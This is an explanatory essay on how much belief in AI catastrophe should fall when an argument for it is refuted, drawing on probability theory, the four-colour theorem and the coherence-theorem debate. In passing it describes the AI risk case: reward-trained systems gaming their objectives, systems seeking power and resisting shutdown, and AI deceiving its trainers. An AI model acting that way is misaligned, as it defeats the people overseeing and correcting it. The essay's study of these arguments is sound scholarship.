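# How much to update when a prominent argument for AI risk is refuted

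## The question and the probability it needs

Some researchers and philosophers hold that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has a substantial chance of causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. This report calls that claim "the conclusion". There are several well-known arguments for it, and critics have attacked most of them, sometimes successfully. Refuting an argument shows that it doesn't support the conclusion as claimed, but not necessarily that the conclusion is false. The question is how much confidence in the conclusion someone who had accepted the argument should lose.

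A reader might come to believe that AI is dangerous through one famous argument, which held that AI would leap from below human ability to far above it, too fast for anyone to correct a mistake. Years later, the reader learns that the argument does not work. It would be easy to conclude either that AI is not dangerous after all, or that nothing has changed because the argument was only one way of explaining a danger that existed anyway.

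The first answer commits the argument from fallacy, which is inferring that a claim is false because someone has argued for it badly. A pupil who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes gets the right answer by an invalid method. Bad arguments exist for nearly every true claim, so finding one doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

The second answer, that belief need not change at all, fails for a different reason. It implies that the argument supported none of the belief and that the reader was never persuaded by it. This is possible, because people do pick up better reasons along the way and forget to credit them, but a reader who gives this answer needs to say what those other reasons are.

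### The four colour theorem

The four-colour problem in mathematics is a case where the truth was eventually established. In 1852 Francis Guthrie, colouring a map of the English counties, noticed that four colours were enough to give neighbouring counties different colours, and asked whether the same holds for every map. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians seem to have accepted it for more than ten years, as Dirac recounts in *Percy John Heawood*. Then in 1890 Heawood exposed a defect in Kempe's reasoning, in a paper whose aims he described as "rather destructive than constructive".

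Kempe had supposed that some map needs five colours, and took the smallest such map. He showed correctly that every map contains a country with at most five neighbours. If that country is left blank, the rest of the map can be coloured with four colours, because it is smaller than the smallest map that needs five. Kempe then freed a colour for the blank country, when necessary, by swapping two colours (red and green, say) along a connected chain of countries. This works when the country has four neighbours, but when it has five, Kempe sometimes needed two swaps at once. Heawood drew a map on which either swap would help alone but each spoils the other. His map was a counterexample to Kempe's method but not to the theorem, since it too can be coloured with four colours.

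Kempe himself told the London Mathematical Society about the error and admitted that he could not repair it, according to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*. The theorem went back to being a conjecture for 86 years. Heawood had rescued enough of the argument to prove that five colours always suffice, and later mathematicians proved the four-colour claim for maps of up to 25 countries, then 35, then 40. As late as the 1960s, E. F. Moore of the University of Wisconsin was still building intricate maps in the hope of finding one that needed a fifth colour, according to *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016). Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken finally proved the theorem in 1976, using Kempe's colour swaps and about 1,200 hours of computer time. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger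 version that also gives a much faster way to find the colouring.

In 1891, a mathematician should have been uncertain whether the four-colour theorem was true. The proof that had justified certainty was gone, so anyone who stayed certain was right only by luck, but the refutation gave no grounds for declaring the theorem false. Confidence should have rested on the remaining evidence, which was that nobody had found a map that needed five colours and that a good part of Kempe's reasoning still stood. The case is famous because the theorem turned out to be true, so it doesn't show how often the conclusions of refuted arguments are true.

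### Credence, odds and bits

Giving a more precise answer than "in between" takes some probability theory. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, given as a probability from 0 to 100%. Under the standard rule, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who learns something new drops every possibility inconsistent with it and scales up their credences in the rest until they again add to 100%. The scaling preserves the ratios between those credences, so ratios are easier to work with than percentages.

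The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 80% is odds of 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. The Bayes factor of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. One multiplication then does the work:

new odds = old odds × Bayes factor

In an example from Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a traveller lands at an airport where one of two friends, Andrew or Betty, has promised to be waiting. At first, each seems equally likely. Andrew is twice as likely as Betty to drive the blue car. Betty is twice as likely to have the car there already, and four times as likely to honk. The traveller finds a blue car already there and honking. The odds that Betty is driving are 1 × ½ × 2 × 4, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. Multiplying the factors is valid only because the three clues are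 independent. For example, Betty is no more likely to honk in one car than in the other.

Evidence can also be measured in bits, where one bit is a factor of two in the odds. The blue car is one bit against Betty, the early arrival is one bit in her favour, and the horn is two bits in her favour. Multiplying the factors is equivalent to adding the bits, so the total is two bits in Betty's favour.

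In a variation of the story, the traveller notices a honking taxi beside the blue car and realises that the noise may have been the taxi's. The traveller can no longer tell whether the blue car honked, so the horn's factor of four drops out. The odds fall from 4:1 to 1:1, and the credence falls from 80% to 50%. It would be silly to stay at 80% or to conclude that Andrew must be driving.

The same loss of evidence lowers a credence by different amounts depending on where it started. Losing one bit, which halves the odds, takes a credence of 90% to about 82%, 50% to 33%, and 10% to about 5%. Two people who began far apart can therefore both be right to change their odds by the same factor after a refutation, yet report drops of quite different sizes.

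### Why a failure has to count

Suppose instead that the street is quiet and the traveller can hear that the blue car does not honk. Betty is then less likely to be the driver than she was in the taxi case. If, for example, Betty honks 80% of the time and Andrew 20%, silence is four times as likely from Andrew, and the odds on Betty drop to 1 to 4, or 20%. A honk would have raised her probability to 80%. Before listening, the traveller put Betty at 50% and thought a honk and a silence equally likely, so the average of the two possible updated probabilities equals the starting 50%.

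The agreement is no accident. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the general rule in an essay called *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. For any claim H and any possible observation E,

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

A person's current credence must equal the average of the credences they might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If one of two outcomes would raise the credence, the other must lower it. Yudkowsky's example of people breaking this rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. An accused woman's evil life counted as proof of guilt, but so did a good life, because witches were thought to feign goodness. Both fear and calm in prison also counted as proof.

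The same rule applies to arguments, as another episode from the four colour problem shows. In September 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who directed the computer centre at Brookhaven laboratory near New York, found that the theorem would follow if a single arrangement of countries passed a certain test. A computer ran the test for twenty-six hours, and the arrangement failed. Suppose an onlooker had beforehand given the theorem a 90% chance of being true and the arrangement a 50% chance of passing (both figures are invented). A pass would have raised the onlooker's probability for the theorem to 100%, so a failure had to lower it to 80%, because the two outcomes were equally likely and had to average 90%. Lowering it to 80% was the right response even though the theorem was in fact true.

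The reader who believed in the AI argument is in the onlooker's position, except that either result is weaker evidence. Suppose, again for illustration, that the reader's credence in the conclusion is 40%, the argument has a 70% chance of surviving close scrutiny in the reader's view, and survival would raise the credence to 46%. Then failure must lower it to 26%, because 0.7 × 46 plus 0.3 × 26 is 40. That lowers the odds by a little under one bit. The possible gain is smaller than the possible loss because the reader was already fairly sure of the argument, so the 40% already included most of the support its survival could add. The loss would be 14 points and the gain 6, a ratio of 70 to 30, which is also the ratio of the chance of survival to the chance of failure.

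An ideal textbook reasoner would see the flaw in the argument on first reading and would never have to learn of it later. Real people cannot do that, so they have to treat the argument's soundness as uncertain and assign it a probability.

How far belief should fall depends on how good an argument the reader expected. The essay *Updating on Bad Arguments* holds that hearing a bad argument for a view is some evidence against it if there was a reasonable chance of hearing a good one. A post on the economics site Econlib recommends asking whether the case for a claim is stronger or weaker than expected, and lowering belief only if it is weaker. By that test, a mediocre argument from a brilliant advocate counts against the claim, because one would have expected a better argument.

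Sometimes, though, we should expect bad arguments even for a true claim. *Bad arguments as evidence* describes a hypothetical world in which God exists and people often see him, but know they would be mocked for saying so. They argue from the evolution of the eye instead, and do it badly. An outsider who refutes that argument has not addressed what convinced them. If believers are likely to argue poorly whether or not they are right, the failure of their argument has a Bayes factor close to one and should change belief very little. Whether this applies to AI risk depends on who made the argument and what else they knew.

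The rule also applies to sceptics. Someone who says that a refutation destroys the case for AI risk must also accept that the argument would have been a reason to worry if it had held up.

### The standard case for AI risk

Most of the famous arguments belong to one family, which starts from misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical survey of the arguments by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, gives examples from systems trained by reward. One system, rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, steered in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Another learned to collect shields in a world with monsters and kept collecting them after the monsters were gone. Two theses suggest why misalignment could be dangerous in more capable systems. According to the orthogonality thesis, arbitrarily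 high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not have humane goals. Instrumental convergence is the claim that certain intermediate aims, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off, are useful for many final goals and so give many different systems a reason to seek power. If such systems may also be able to get power, and competition may push companies and governments to deploy them anyway, catastrophe becomes a real possibility.

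Neither thesis settles what goals future systems will have. The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. Instrumental convergence concerns goals in general, and the goals that training produces may be atypical. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, finds a weaker step earlier in the argument, the idea that advanced systems will be "goal-directed" at all. Customers may pay for systems that pursue goals modestly, as a good employee does, while the argument depends on systems that use every available means to achieve their goals. Grace adds that it may be possible to fill this kind of gap.

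Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat the arguments as attempts to show that catastrophe is plausible, not to prove it, and consider the main questions unsettled. Kempe's proof, if sound, would have justified certainty, so its failure could warrant a large drop in confidence. An argument that could only show catastrophe to be plausible would have raised its probability less, so refuting that argument usually lowers the probability less.

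A reader can work out in stages how much to lower their probability that the conclusion is true. The first step is to establish what the refutation shows, since some objections only remove support for the conclusion and others are evidence against it. The reader then estimates how much of their belief rested on the argument and considers the other ways the conclusion could be true. The next step is to ask why this argument became the best known, and to allow for the unequal effort people put into finding arguments and finding objections. The last step is to consider any argument that has replaced the failed one. The arguments in circulation have changed since 2014, and a replacement can be a sign of learning or of attachment to the conclusion. Two worked examples then apply these steps with numbers, one to the argument from a sudden jump in ability and the other to an argument about AI systems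 that learn to deceive their trainers.

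## Establish what the refutation shows

People call an argument refuted because of quite different flaws, and how far belief should move depends on the flaw. Suppose an engineer argues that a bridge will collapse within twenty years because its cables have rusted. A critic could refute this argument in at least four ways.

The inference may be invalid, so that the premises could all be true and the conclusion false. The engineer may have reasoned that every similar bridge that collapsed had rusty cables, so this rusty bridge will collapse too. That doesn't follow, because many rusty bridges may never fall. Pointing out the error doesn't show that the bridge is safe, so belief that it will collapse should return to whatever level the other evidence supports. Kempe's proof failed this way at the step where he swapped colours twice.

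Alternatively, a premise may be false. If the brown stain on the cables is only paint, the argument is worthless, and the discovery is also somewhat reassuring, because clean cables are less likely to snap than cables in unknown condition. Finding a false premise isn't always reassuring, though. If the engineer relied on an inspection that never took place, learning this leaves the condition of the cables as uncertain as it was before anyone mentioned an inspection.

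In other cases the premises are true but prove less than the engineer claimed. For example, the cables may have rusted but lost only 5% of their strength. Collapse is still a little more likely than it would be with new cables, so belief that the bridge will collapse should fall only part of the way.

Finally, the critic may have refuted a claim the engineer never made. If a newspaper wrongly reports that the engineer expects a collapse this winter, and the critic shows that the cables will last until spring, belief in a collapse within twenty years should hardly change. The same applies if the critic refutes only the most careless of several engineers.

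### Undercutting and rebutting defeaters

Philosophers use the word "defeater" for information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock 1994) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion. An undercutting defeater attacks the link between the reason and the conclusion, by giving grounds to doubt that the reason would hold only if the conclusion were true. In Pollock's example, an object looks red, which is normally a good reason to think it is red. Someone who learns that red lamps are shining on it, and that such lamps can make other things look red, can no longer draw that inference. But red lamps can shine on red objects too, so they are no reason to think the object is some other colour.

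*Undercutting Defeat* (McGrath, 2021) uses a news story to illustrate the difference between rebutting and undercutting a belief. A reader believes, because of a Buzzfeed report, that an official persuaded someone to lie under oath. If two major newspapers independently report that the official did no such thing, their reports rebut the belief. If the reader learns that Buzzfeed relied on one anonymous source with a personal interest in the story, that undercuts the belief. The official may still be guilty, but the Buzzfeed report is no longer much of a reason to think so. McGrath adds that the same information can both rebut and undercut a belief.

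People can also be wrong about what their belief is based on. McGrath discusses a case, adapted from the philosopher Scott Sturgeon, of a milk taster who thinks she judges milk by taste but actually judges it by smell. If she hears that her sense of taste is unreliable, she has reason to distrust her verdict, even though her evidence comes from smell and is unaffected. McGrath calls this higher-order defeat, because it works through a belief about where another belief came from. Someone who credits their worry about AI to a famous argument, but got it from somewhere else, is in the same position when the argument fails. They should doubt their belief until they work out what it is based on.

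### The distinction in probabilities

Philosophers have since restated Pollock's distinction in terms of probability. Let H be the claim, E the evidence or argument for it, and D the defeater. The odds after learning both E and D are

new odds = old odds × BF(D) × BF(E given D)

BF(D) is the Bayes factor of the defeater by itself, P(D given H) / P(D given not-H). BF(E given D) is the Bayes factor that E still has for someone who already knows D, which is P(E given H and D) / P(E given not-H and D). The defeater is rebutting if BF(D) is less than 1, or equivalently if P(H given D) < P(H). It is undercutting if BF(E given D) < BF(E), so that the evidence counts for less than it did. (There are other ways to measure support, and a few cases count as undercutting on one measure but not on another.)

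For an invented example, take a ball from a box in which half the balls are red and half are white. Red balls always look red, and white balls look red one time in ten. This ball looks red, which has a Bayes factor of 10. The observer might then learn one of three things:

- The lamp overhead is red and makes every ball look red. It is equally likely to be on for either colour.
- A clerk's record lists the ball as white. Such a record is forty times likelier for a white ball than for a red one, and the clerk's mistakes have nothing to do with how the ball looks.
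- The lamp is red, and the owner switches it on three times as often for white balls as for red ones, to pass them off as red.

| What the observer learns | BF(D) | BF(E given D) | Odds of red | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | none | 10 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| Red lamp | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Clerk's record | 1/40 | 10 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Owner's trick with the lamp | 1/3 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% |

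The red lamp only undercuts, so the observer returns to 50%, their credence before looking. The clerk's record only rebuts. The ball's appearance is still as good evidence as it was, but the record outweighs it. The owner's trick does both. Only the record and the trick lower the credence below 50%. Similarly, the failure of an argument for AI risk is usually not enough reason to think catastrophe less likely than one did before hearing the argument.

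There is an exception when new information turns evidence for a claim into evidence against it. Suppose a hallway light has two switches, and flipping either one changes whether the light is on. The light was off last night, and each switch had a 20% chance of being flipped since then, so the chance that the light is on is 32%. Learning that one switch was flipped raises the chance to 80%, but learning that the other was flipped too lowers it to zero.

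Evidence can also lose force without being shown to be unreliable. Suppose two newspapers report the same event, each report has a Bayes factor of 4, and the starting odds are even. If the newspapers worked independently, the odds become 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If the second newspaper reprinted the first one's report, the reprint adds nothing for someone who has read the original, so BF(E2 given E1) is 1 although BF(E2) is 4. The odds are then 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Treating the reports as independent in that case would count the same evidence twice, even if both newspapers are accurate.

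Some philosophers argue that probabilities alone don't show why a piece of evidence has stopped mattering. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but it adds nothing for someone who has measured the air pressure directly, so its remaining Bayes factor is 1. It would also be 1 if the barometer were broken, but a broken barometer no longer responds to the pressure, while a working one still does. These philosophers call the first case "screening-off" and the second "undercutting", and use causal models to distinguish them. The difference matters for arguments too, because an argument that better evidence has made unnecessary hasn't failed, and its conclusion may be as well supported as ever.

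### The coherence argument

The coherence argument has drawn several of these kinds of objection. It starts from theorems about consistent choice and ends with the claim that advanced AI will maximise a utility function. This claim is narrower than the conclusion about catastrophe but was meant to support it, because a system that relentlessly maximises something may seek power and resist shutdown.

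A utility function gives each possible outcome a number. The expected utility of an option is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

EU(option) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome given option) × U(outcome)

The case for maximising expected utility starts from the trouble that inconsistent preferences can cause. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples might pay a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to get the apple back, losing three pence for nothing. Philosophers call this a money pump. It is an example of a dominated strategy, which is worse than some available alternative in some way the chooser cares about and better in no such way. The coherence argument has two premises. The first is that there are theorems showing that any agent that cannot be described as maximising expected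 utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. The second is that sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue them.

The best known of the theorems is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent's preferences between gambles fit the formula for expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
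- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y still prefers X when both come mixed with the same chance of some third thing.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018) objected to what people inferred from such theorems, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. To construct one, let U(h, a) equal 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. Whatever the agent does then scores the maximum. This works for a robot that only twitches, and for an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. Neither is pursuing anything in the ordinary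 sense, so knowing that a system maximises some utility function doesn't show that it has goals, let alone dangerous ones.

The construction also weakens the warning that a slightly wrong utility function would be disastrous. If the function marks whole histories of the world as good or bad, a small error might mean that one person needlessly stubs a toe. The warning applies to systems with simple, far-reaching goals, and the theorems don't show that AI will have those. Shah denied that intelligence alone implies goals, but he left open whether people are likely to build AI that has them.

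Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that what matters is whether goal-directed behaviour is probable, not whether coherence logically implies it. Her example is an assistant program that accepts a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, then takes $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for evening access, when $5 would have bought unrestricted access. An outsider could invent a utility function that this sequence maximises. But if the program actually prefers saving money and getting better access, its choices work against its preferences, and its developers have a reason to fix it. The program may have a reason to fix itself too, if it can change its own preferences, and competition may favour programs that waste less. Grace expects such corrections to produce a shrewder version of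 the same program more often than one that is content to twitch. She doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years.

Shah and Grace are both largely right, and their claims are compatible. Shah showed that the theorems don't prove that advanced AI will have goals. Grace gave reasons to think that pressure towards consistency still makes goals somewhat more likely. Someone who had treated the theorems as a proof should give up that certainty but keep a modest Bayes factor in favour of advanced AI having goals.

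In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) argued against the first premise. He examined the theorems that writers on AI had cited and found that none matched those writers' description. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show that people with inconsistent credences can accept bets that guarantee a loss, concern beliefs and put no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

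Thornley thinks the argument fails on completeness. Someone may be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, and may still be unable to rank them when a dollar is added to the egg. If they were indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent that has one cannot be described as maximising expected utility.

Thornley argues that an agent with a gap can avoid money pumps by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Without this policy, the owner of an egg and a dollar might swap them for the album, then swap the album for an egg without the dollar. Each swap is permissible, but together they leave the owner a dollar poorer with nothing in return. With the policy, the owner refuses the second swap and keeps the album. Thornley shows that the policy never forces an agent to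 act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent avoids dominated strategies without maximising expected utility, which the first premise was supposed to rule out.

Shah disputed Thornley's framing in the comments, offering a short theorem which shows that an agent nobody can money-pump has no circular preferences. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that avoiding circular preferences is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. Shah then agreed that no coherence theorems exist in Thornley's sense, but thought the definition strange and the criticism of earlier writers unfair, since a summary in plain English can't list every assumption behind a theorem. If he is right, Thornley refuted a careless wording of the argument. The careful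 wording has a true first premise, that agents with complete preferences must maximise expected utility or risk pursuing dominated strategies. But it also needs the premise that advanced AI will have complete preferences, which Thornley doubts.

The objection also weakens the support the argument gets from the number of theorems behind it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a passage Thornley quotes, compared the theorems to multiple spotlights shining on the same mathematical structure. But completeness is necessary for maximising expected utility, so any theorem that reaches that conclusion has to assume completeness or derive it from something else. If most of them assume it, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to many independent ones.

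Both objections mainly undercut the argument from the theorems. A person who had never heard of the theorems would learn little from the objections about whether AI will have goals. The objections also slightly rebut the conclusion, because Shah suggested that developers might deliberately build capable systems without goals of the worrying kind, and if that is practical, catastrophe is less likely. On the other side, training could still make AI goal-directed, because developers who reward a system for results over many steps will tend to weed out behaviour that goes in circles. That is a claim about how people build AI, and it needs its own evidence. Shah and Thornley ended up agreeing that coherence theorems alone can't establish AI risk, and that there are other plausible arguments that AI will be goal-directed.

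### True premises that prove too little

Ben Garfinkel, a prominent critic of the classic arguments for AI risk, has had to clarify that he objects to the conclusions people drew from the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. He does not think the theses themselves are false as usually stated. He thinks they are not nearly enough to establish a high level of risk, although many presentations treated them as if they almost were. By contrast, he thinks the premise of a sudden, extreme and localised jump in AI progress may simply be wrong.

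A reader who hears only that Garfinkel "refuted the classic arguments" could easily lower their credence too far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reader started at 10% and gave the two theses a combined Bayes factor of 10, which raised their credence to 53%. If the factor should have been 2, the right credence is about 18%. Going back to 10% would treat the theses as no evidence at all, when Garfinkel showed only that they are weaker evidence than claimed.

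### Questions to ask about a refutation

It helps to check whether the critic answered the argument as its best defenders make it. This means finding the argument in a defender's own words and locating the step that fails. If nobody can name that step, the refutation may be only a general impression that experts have moved on.

A refuted argument may still work with a weaker premise or a weaker conclusion. Thornley's objection leaves a true theorem about agents with complete preferences, and Shah's does not rule out Grace's claim about probabilities. Any support the remaining argument gives for AI risk should still count.

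If an objection would lower credence in AI risk even for someone who had never heard the argument, it rebuts the conclusion as well as undercutting the argument. Evidence that capable AI can be useful without pursuing goals would reassure such a person, but learning that a theorem has an extra assumption would not.

How far to update depends partly on how likely the refutation is to be right. *Defeaters in Epistemology*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a well-known case in which a witness sees Tom Grabit leave a library with a stolen book under his coat. Tom's mother says that he was abroad that day and that his identical twin was at the library. This would be a strong objection to the witness's story, but she is a compulsive liar and there is no twin. Refutations of arguments about AI can also rest on mistakes, and a critic's forecast needs as much checking as the forecast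 it is meant to replace. A refutation is more likely to be right if the other side concedes the point, as Kempe did about his proof and Shah did about Thornley's reading of the theorems. If the point is still disputed, readers should estimate the probability that the refutation is right and use it to calculate how far to revise their view.

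## Calculate how far your belief rested on the argument

Let H be the conclusion, and let A be the claim that a particular argument for it is sound. H can be true along with A or true without it, and adding the probabilities of those two possibilities gives the rule of conservation of expected evidence, with A in place of an observation:

P(H) = P(H given A) × P(A) + P(H given not-A) × P(not-A)

In logic, a sound argument is a valid one with true premises, so its conclusion must be true and P(H given A) is 100%. Most arguments for AI risk are meant only to show that catastrophe is plausible. Calling one of these "sound" can mean that it gives as much support as its defenders think it does, and P(H given A) can then be well below 100%. P(H given not-A) is the probability a person would give H if the argument failed, and we can call it the fallback credence.

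Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader thinks the argument is 60% likely to be sound. The reader would give the conclusion a probability of 42% if the argument is sound and 12% if it is not. The reader's credence in the conclusion should then be 0.6 × 42% + 0.4 × 12% = 30%.

If a critic refutes the argument beyond doubt, P(A) drops to zero, P(not-A) rises to 100%, and the reader's credence falls from 30% to 12%. Removing the 25.2 and keeping the 4.8 would give too low a figure, because the 4.8 was calculated with a 40% chance that the argument was unsound, and that chance is now 100%.

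The reader has lost 18 points. A little algebra gives the loss from any certain refutation:

loss = P(A) × [P(H given A) − P(H given not-A)]

In this case it is 0.6 × 30, or 18. A refutation lowers a person's belief most if they were confident in the argument and also thought a lot depended on it.

Few refutations are certain to be right. If the reader thinks this one is 80% likely to be right, and the step it attacks was the only doubtful one, the argument still has a 20% chance of being sound. The reader's credence becomes 0.2 × 42 + 0.8 × 12, or 18%. But the argument may have other flaws. If the reader would return to 60% confidence in it after learning that the critic was wrong, their credence becomes 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 12, or 15.6%. Most readers should end up between these figures, because they should trust an argument somewhat more after it survives a serious objection.

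Both answers follow Jeffrey's rule, which Eva and Hartmann (2018) describe in *Bayesian Argumentation and the Value of Logical Validity* as the standard Bayesian treatment of learning something without becoming certain of it. The reader changes their credence in A, holds P(H given A) and P(H given not-A) fixed, and recalculates everything else. If the refutation also includes direct evidence against the conclusion, those two probabilities change too, and the reader has to estimate them again.

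### Risk estimates that may be mistaken

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the same formula to correct reassuring estimates of risk. Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure applies only if the report's reasoning is sound. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that the reasoning is seriously flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

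Assuming that only one report in a thousand is flawed may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

One of their examples is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, which some people feared might produce a kind of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more strange matter. An influential analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation, but it relied on about thirty steps. Even if each step had only a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the analysis reported.

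The reasoning behind the collider's safety case had a flaw. Physicists had argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, and that the Earth, the Moon and the stars are still here. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. The Earth's survival was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed. They corrected for this and arrived at a risk below one in a trillion per year. The corrected argument was even more reassuring than the original, but it relied on a complicated model of how planets form, which could also be wrong.

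Ord and colleagues wanted to correct very small estimates, and they say their correction hardly matters for moderate ones. It might turn 0.001% into 0.002%, but it would only turn 10% into 10.001%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* disaster, points out that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. The formula is still useful for AI risk, because the correction to a moderate estimate is small only if the argument is very unlikely to be flawed. If a reader gives an argument a 40% chance of being unsound, the fallback credence strongly affects their overall probability, whatever the size of the argument's estimate.

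The direction of the correction also differs. Doubts about an argument for safety usually raise the probability of disaster, and doubts about one for danger usually lower it. Applying the formula only to reassuring safety reports, or only to alarming ones, is selective.

Ord and colleagues also applied the formula to their own method. If there were a 90% chance that the method is wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value, the estimate in their example would still be 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million. That is a hundred times the reported figure, so a criticism that is probably mistaken can still matter a lot when the two possible answers are far apart.

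### Estimating the fallback credence

If the refutation is certain, the reader's new credence equals the fallback credence, so the formula gives an answer only if the reader has already estimated the fallback credence. The table shows how much the size of the update depends on that estimate. In every row, the reader starts at 30% and thinks the argument is 60% likely to be sound.

| Fallback credence | Credence if the argument is sound | Points lost in a certain refutation |
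|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49% | 28 |
| 12% | 42% | 18 |
| 25% | 33% | 5 |
| 30% | 30% | 0 |

Four people can agree on the overall risk and on how likely the argument is to be sound, yet disagree completely about how much its refutation should change their estimate of that risk.

People are also least likely to have thought about this number, because an argument's defenders explain what follows if they are right, and seldom what would follow if they were wrong. Ord and colleagues met this problem with the Large Hadron Collider. They called the probability of disaster given a flawed safety argument the hardest part of their formula to estimate. For illustration, they supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the machine, at a time when the Earth had about 6.5 billion people. If the safety argument had a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of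 disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without an argument for it.

It helps to ask what you would believe if nobody had ever made the argument. Daniel Garber (1983) suggests a similar test for evidence in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*. A long-known fact supports a theory, on his proposal, if discovering the fact would have raised our credence had we not already known it. He admits that the details are hard to settle, because it is not obvious what else we would have believed without knowing the fact. The same problem arises with arguments, but some of it is avoidable.

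The reader's credence without the argument may differ from what it was before they encountered the argument. Someone whose credence was 3% in 2014 may since have learned about trained systems that pursued aims nobody intended, such as the one in the boat-racing game. That evidence still counts after the argument is refuted, even if the reader only looked for it because of the argument. But the reader has to remove anything that depended on the argument. If part of their credence came from trusting experts who had been persuaded by the same argument, they have to remove some of that trust too.

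A reader's credence after an argument is refuted can also differ from what it would be if nobody had made the argument. The fallback credence is a weighted average over the ways the argument could fail. Suppose the reader would be at 14% if the inference turned out to be invalid and at 8% if a key premise turned out to be false, and thinks the invalid inference twice as likely. The average is 12%. Once the critic has shown which flaw the argument has, the reader should use the figure for that flaw. Imagining that nobody had made the argument usually gives a figure close to the 14%.

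The question helps even someone who had no doubts about the argument. A mathematician who was certain in 1885 that Kempe had proved the four-colour theorem gave "the proof is flawed" a probability of zero. The probability of the theorem given a flawed proof was then zero divided by zero, which is undefined. But the mathematician could still have asked how likely the theorem would have seemed if Kempe had never published his proof.

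Checking the estimates against one another can reveal inconsistencies. Suppose someone's credence in the conclusion is 30%, they think the argument is 60% likely to be sound, and they say they would be 90% sure of the conclusion if it were. These can't all be right, because the last two figures imply a credence of at least 54% (0.6 × 0.9). If they instead keep the first two figures and say they would still be at 25% if the argument were unsound, their credence if it is sound must be about 33%. Those estimates are consistent, but the argument then makes too little difference to be the main reason for their concern.

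None of these estimates will be precise. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and that people who must make a decision have to use rough estimates. A reader unsure whether the fallback credence is 8% or 16% can do the calculation with both figures, which shows that if they are certain of the refutation, they should lower their credence by between 14 and 22 percentage points.

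### Dividing out a Bayes factor

Some people remember how much an argument moved them. They can undo the change with odds:

new odds = current odds ÷ Bayes factor once granted to the argument

The reader in the example went from 12% (odds of 3 to 22) to 30% (odds of 3 to 7). The argument therefore multiplied the odds by 22/7, or about 3.1, which is about 1.65 bits of evidence. Dividing the new odds by 22/7 returns the reader to 12%, the same result as the formula.

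The two methods agree only if the factor already includes the reader's doubts about the argument. If the reader had been certain the argument was sound, it would have raised their belief from 12% to 42%, a factor of about 5.3 in the odds. Suppose the reader remembers thinking "this raises the odds about fivefold if it works" and divides their current odds by 5.3. The result, 7.5%, is too low because the reader had doubts about the argument and never raised their odds by the full factor.

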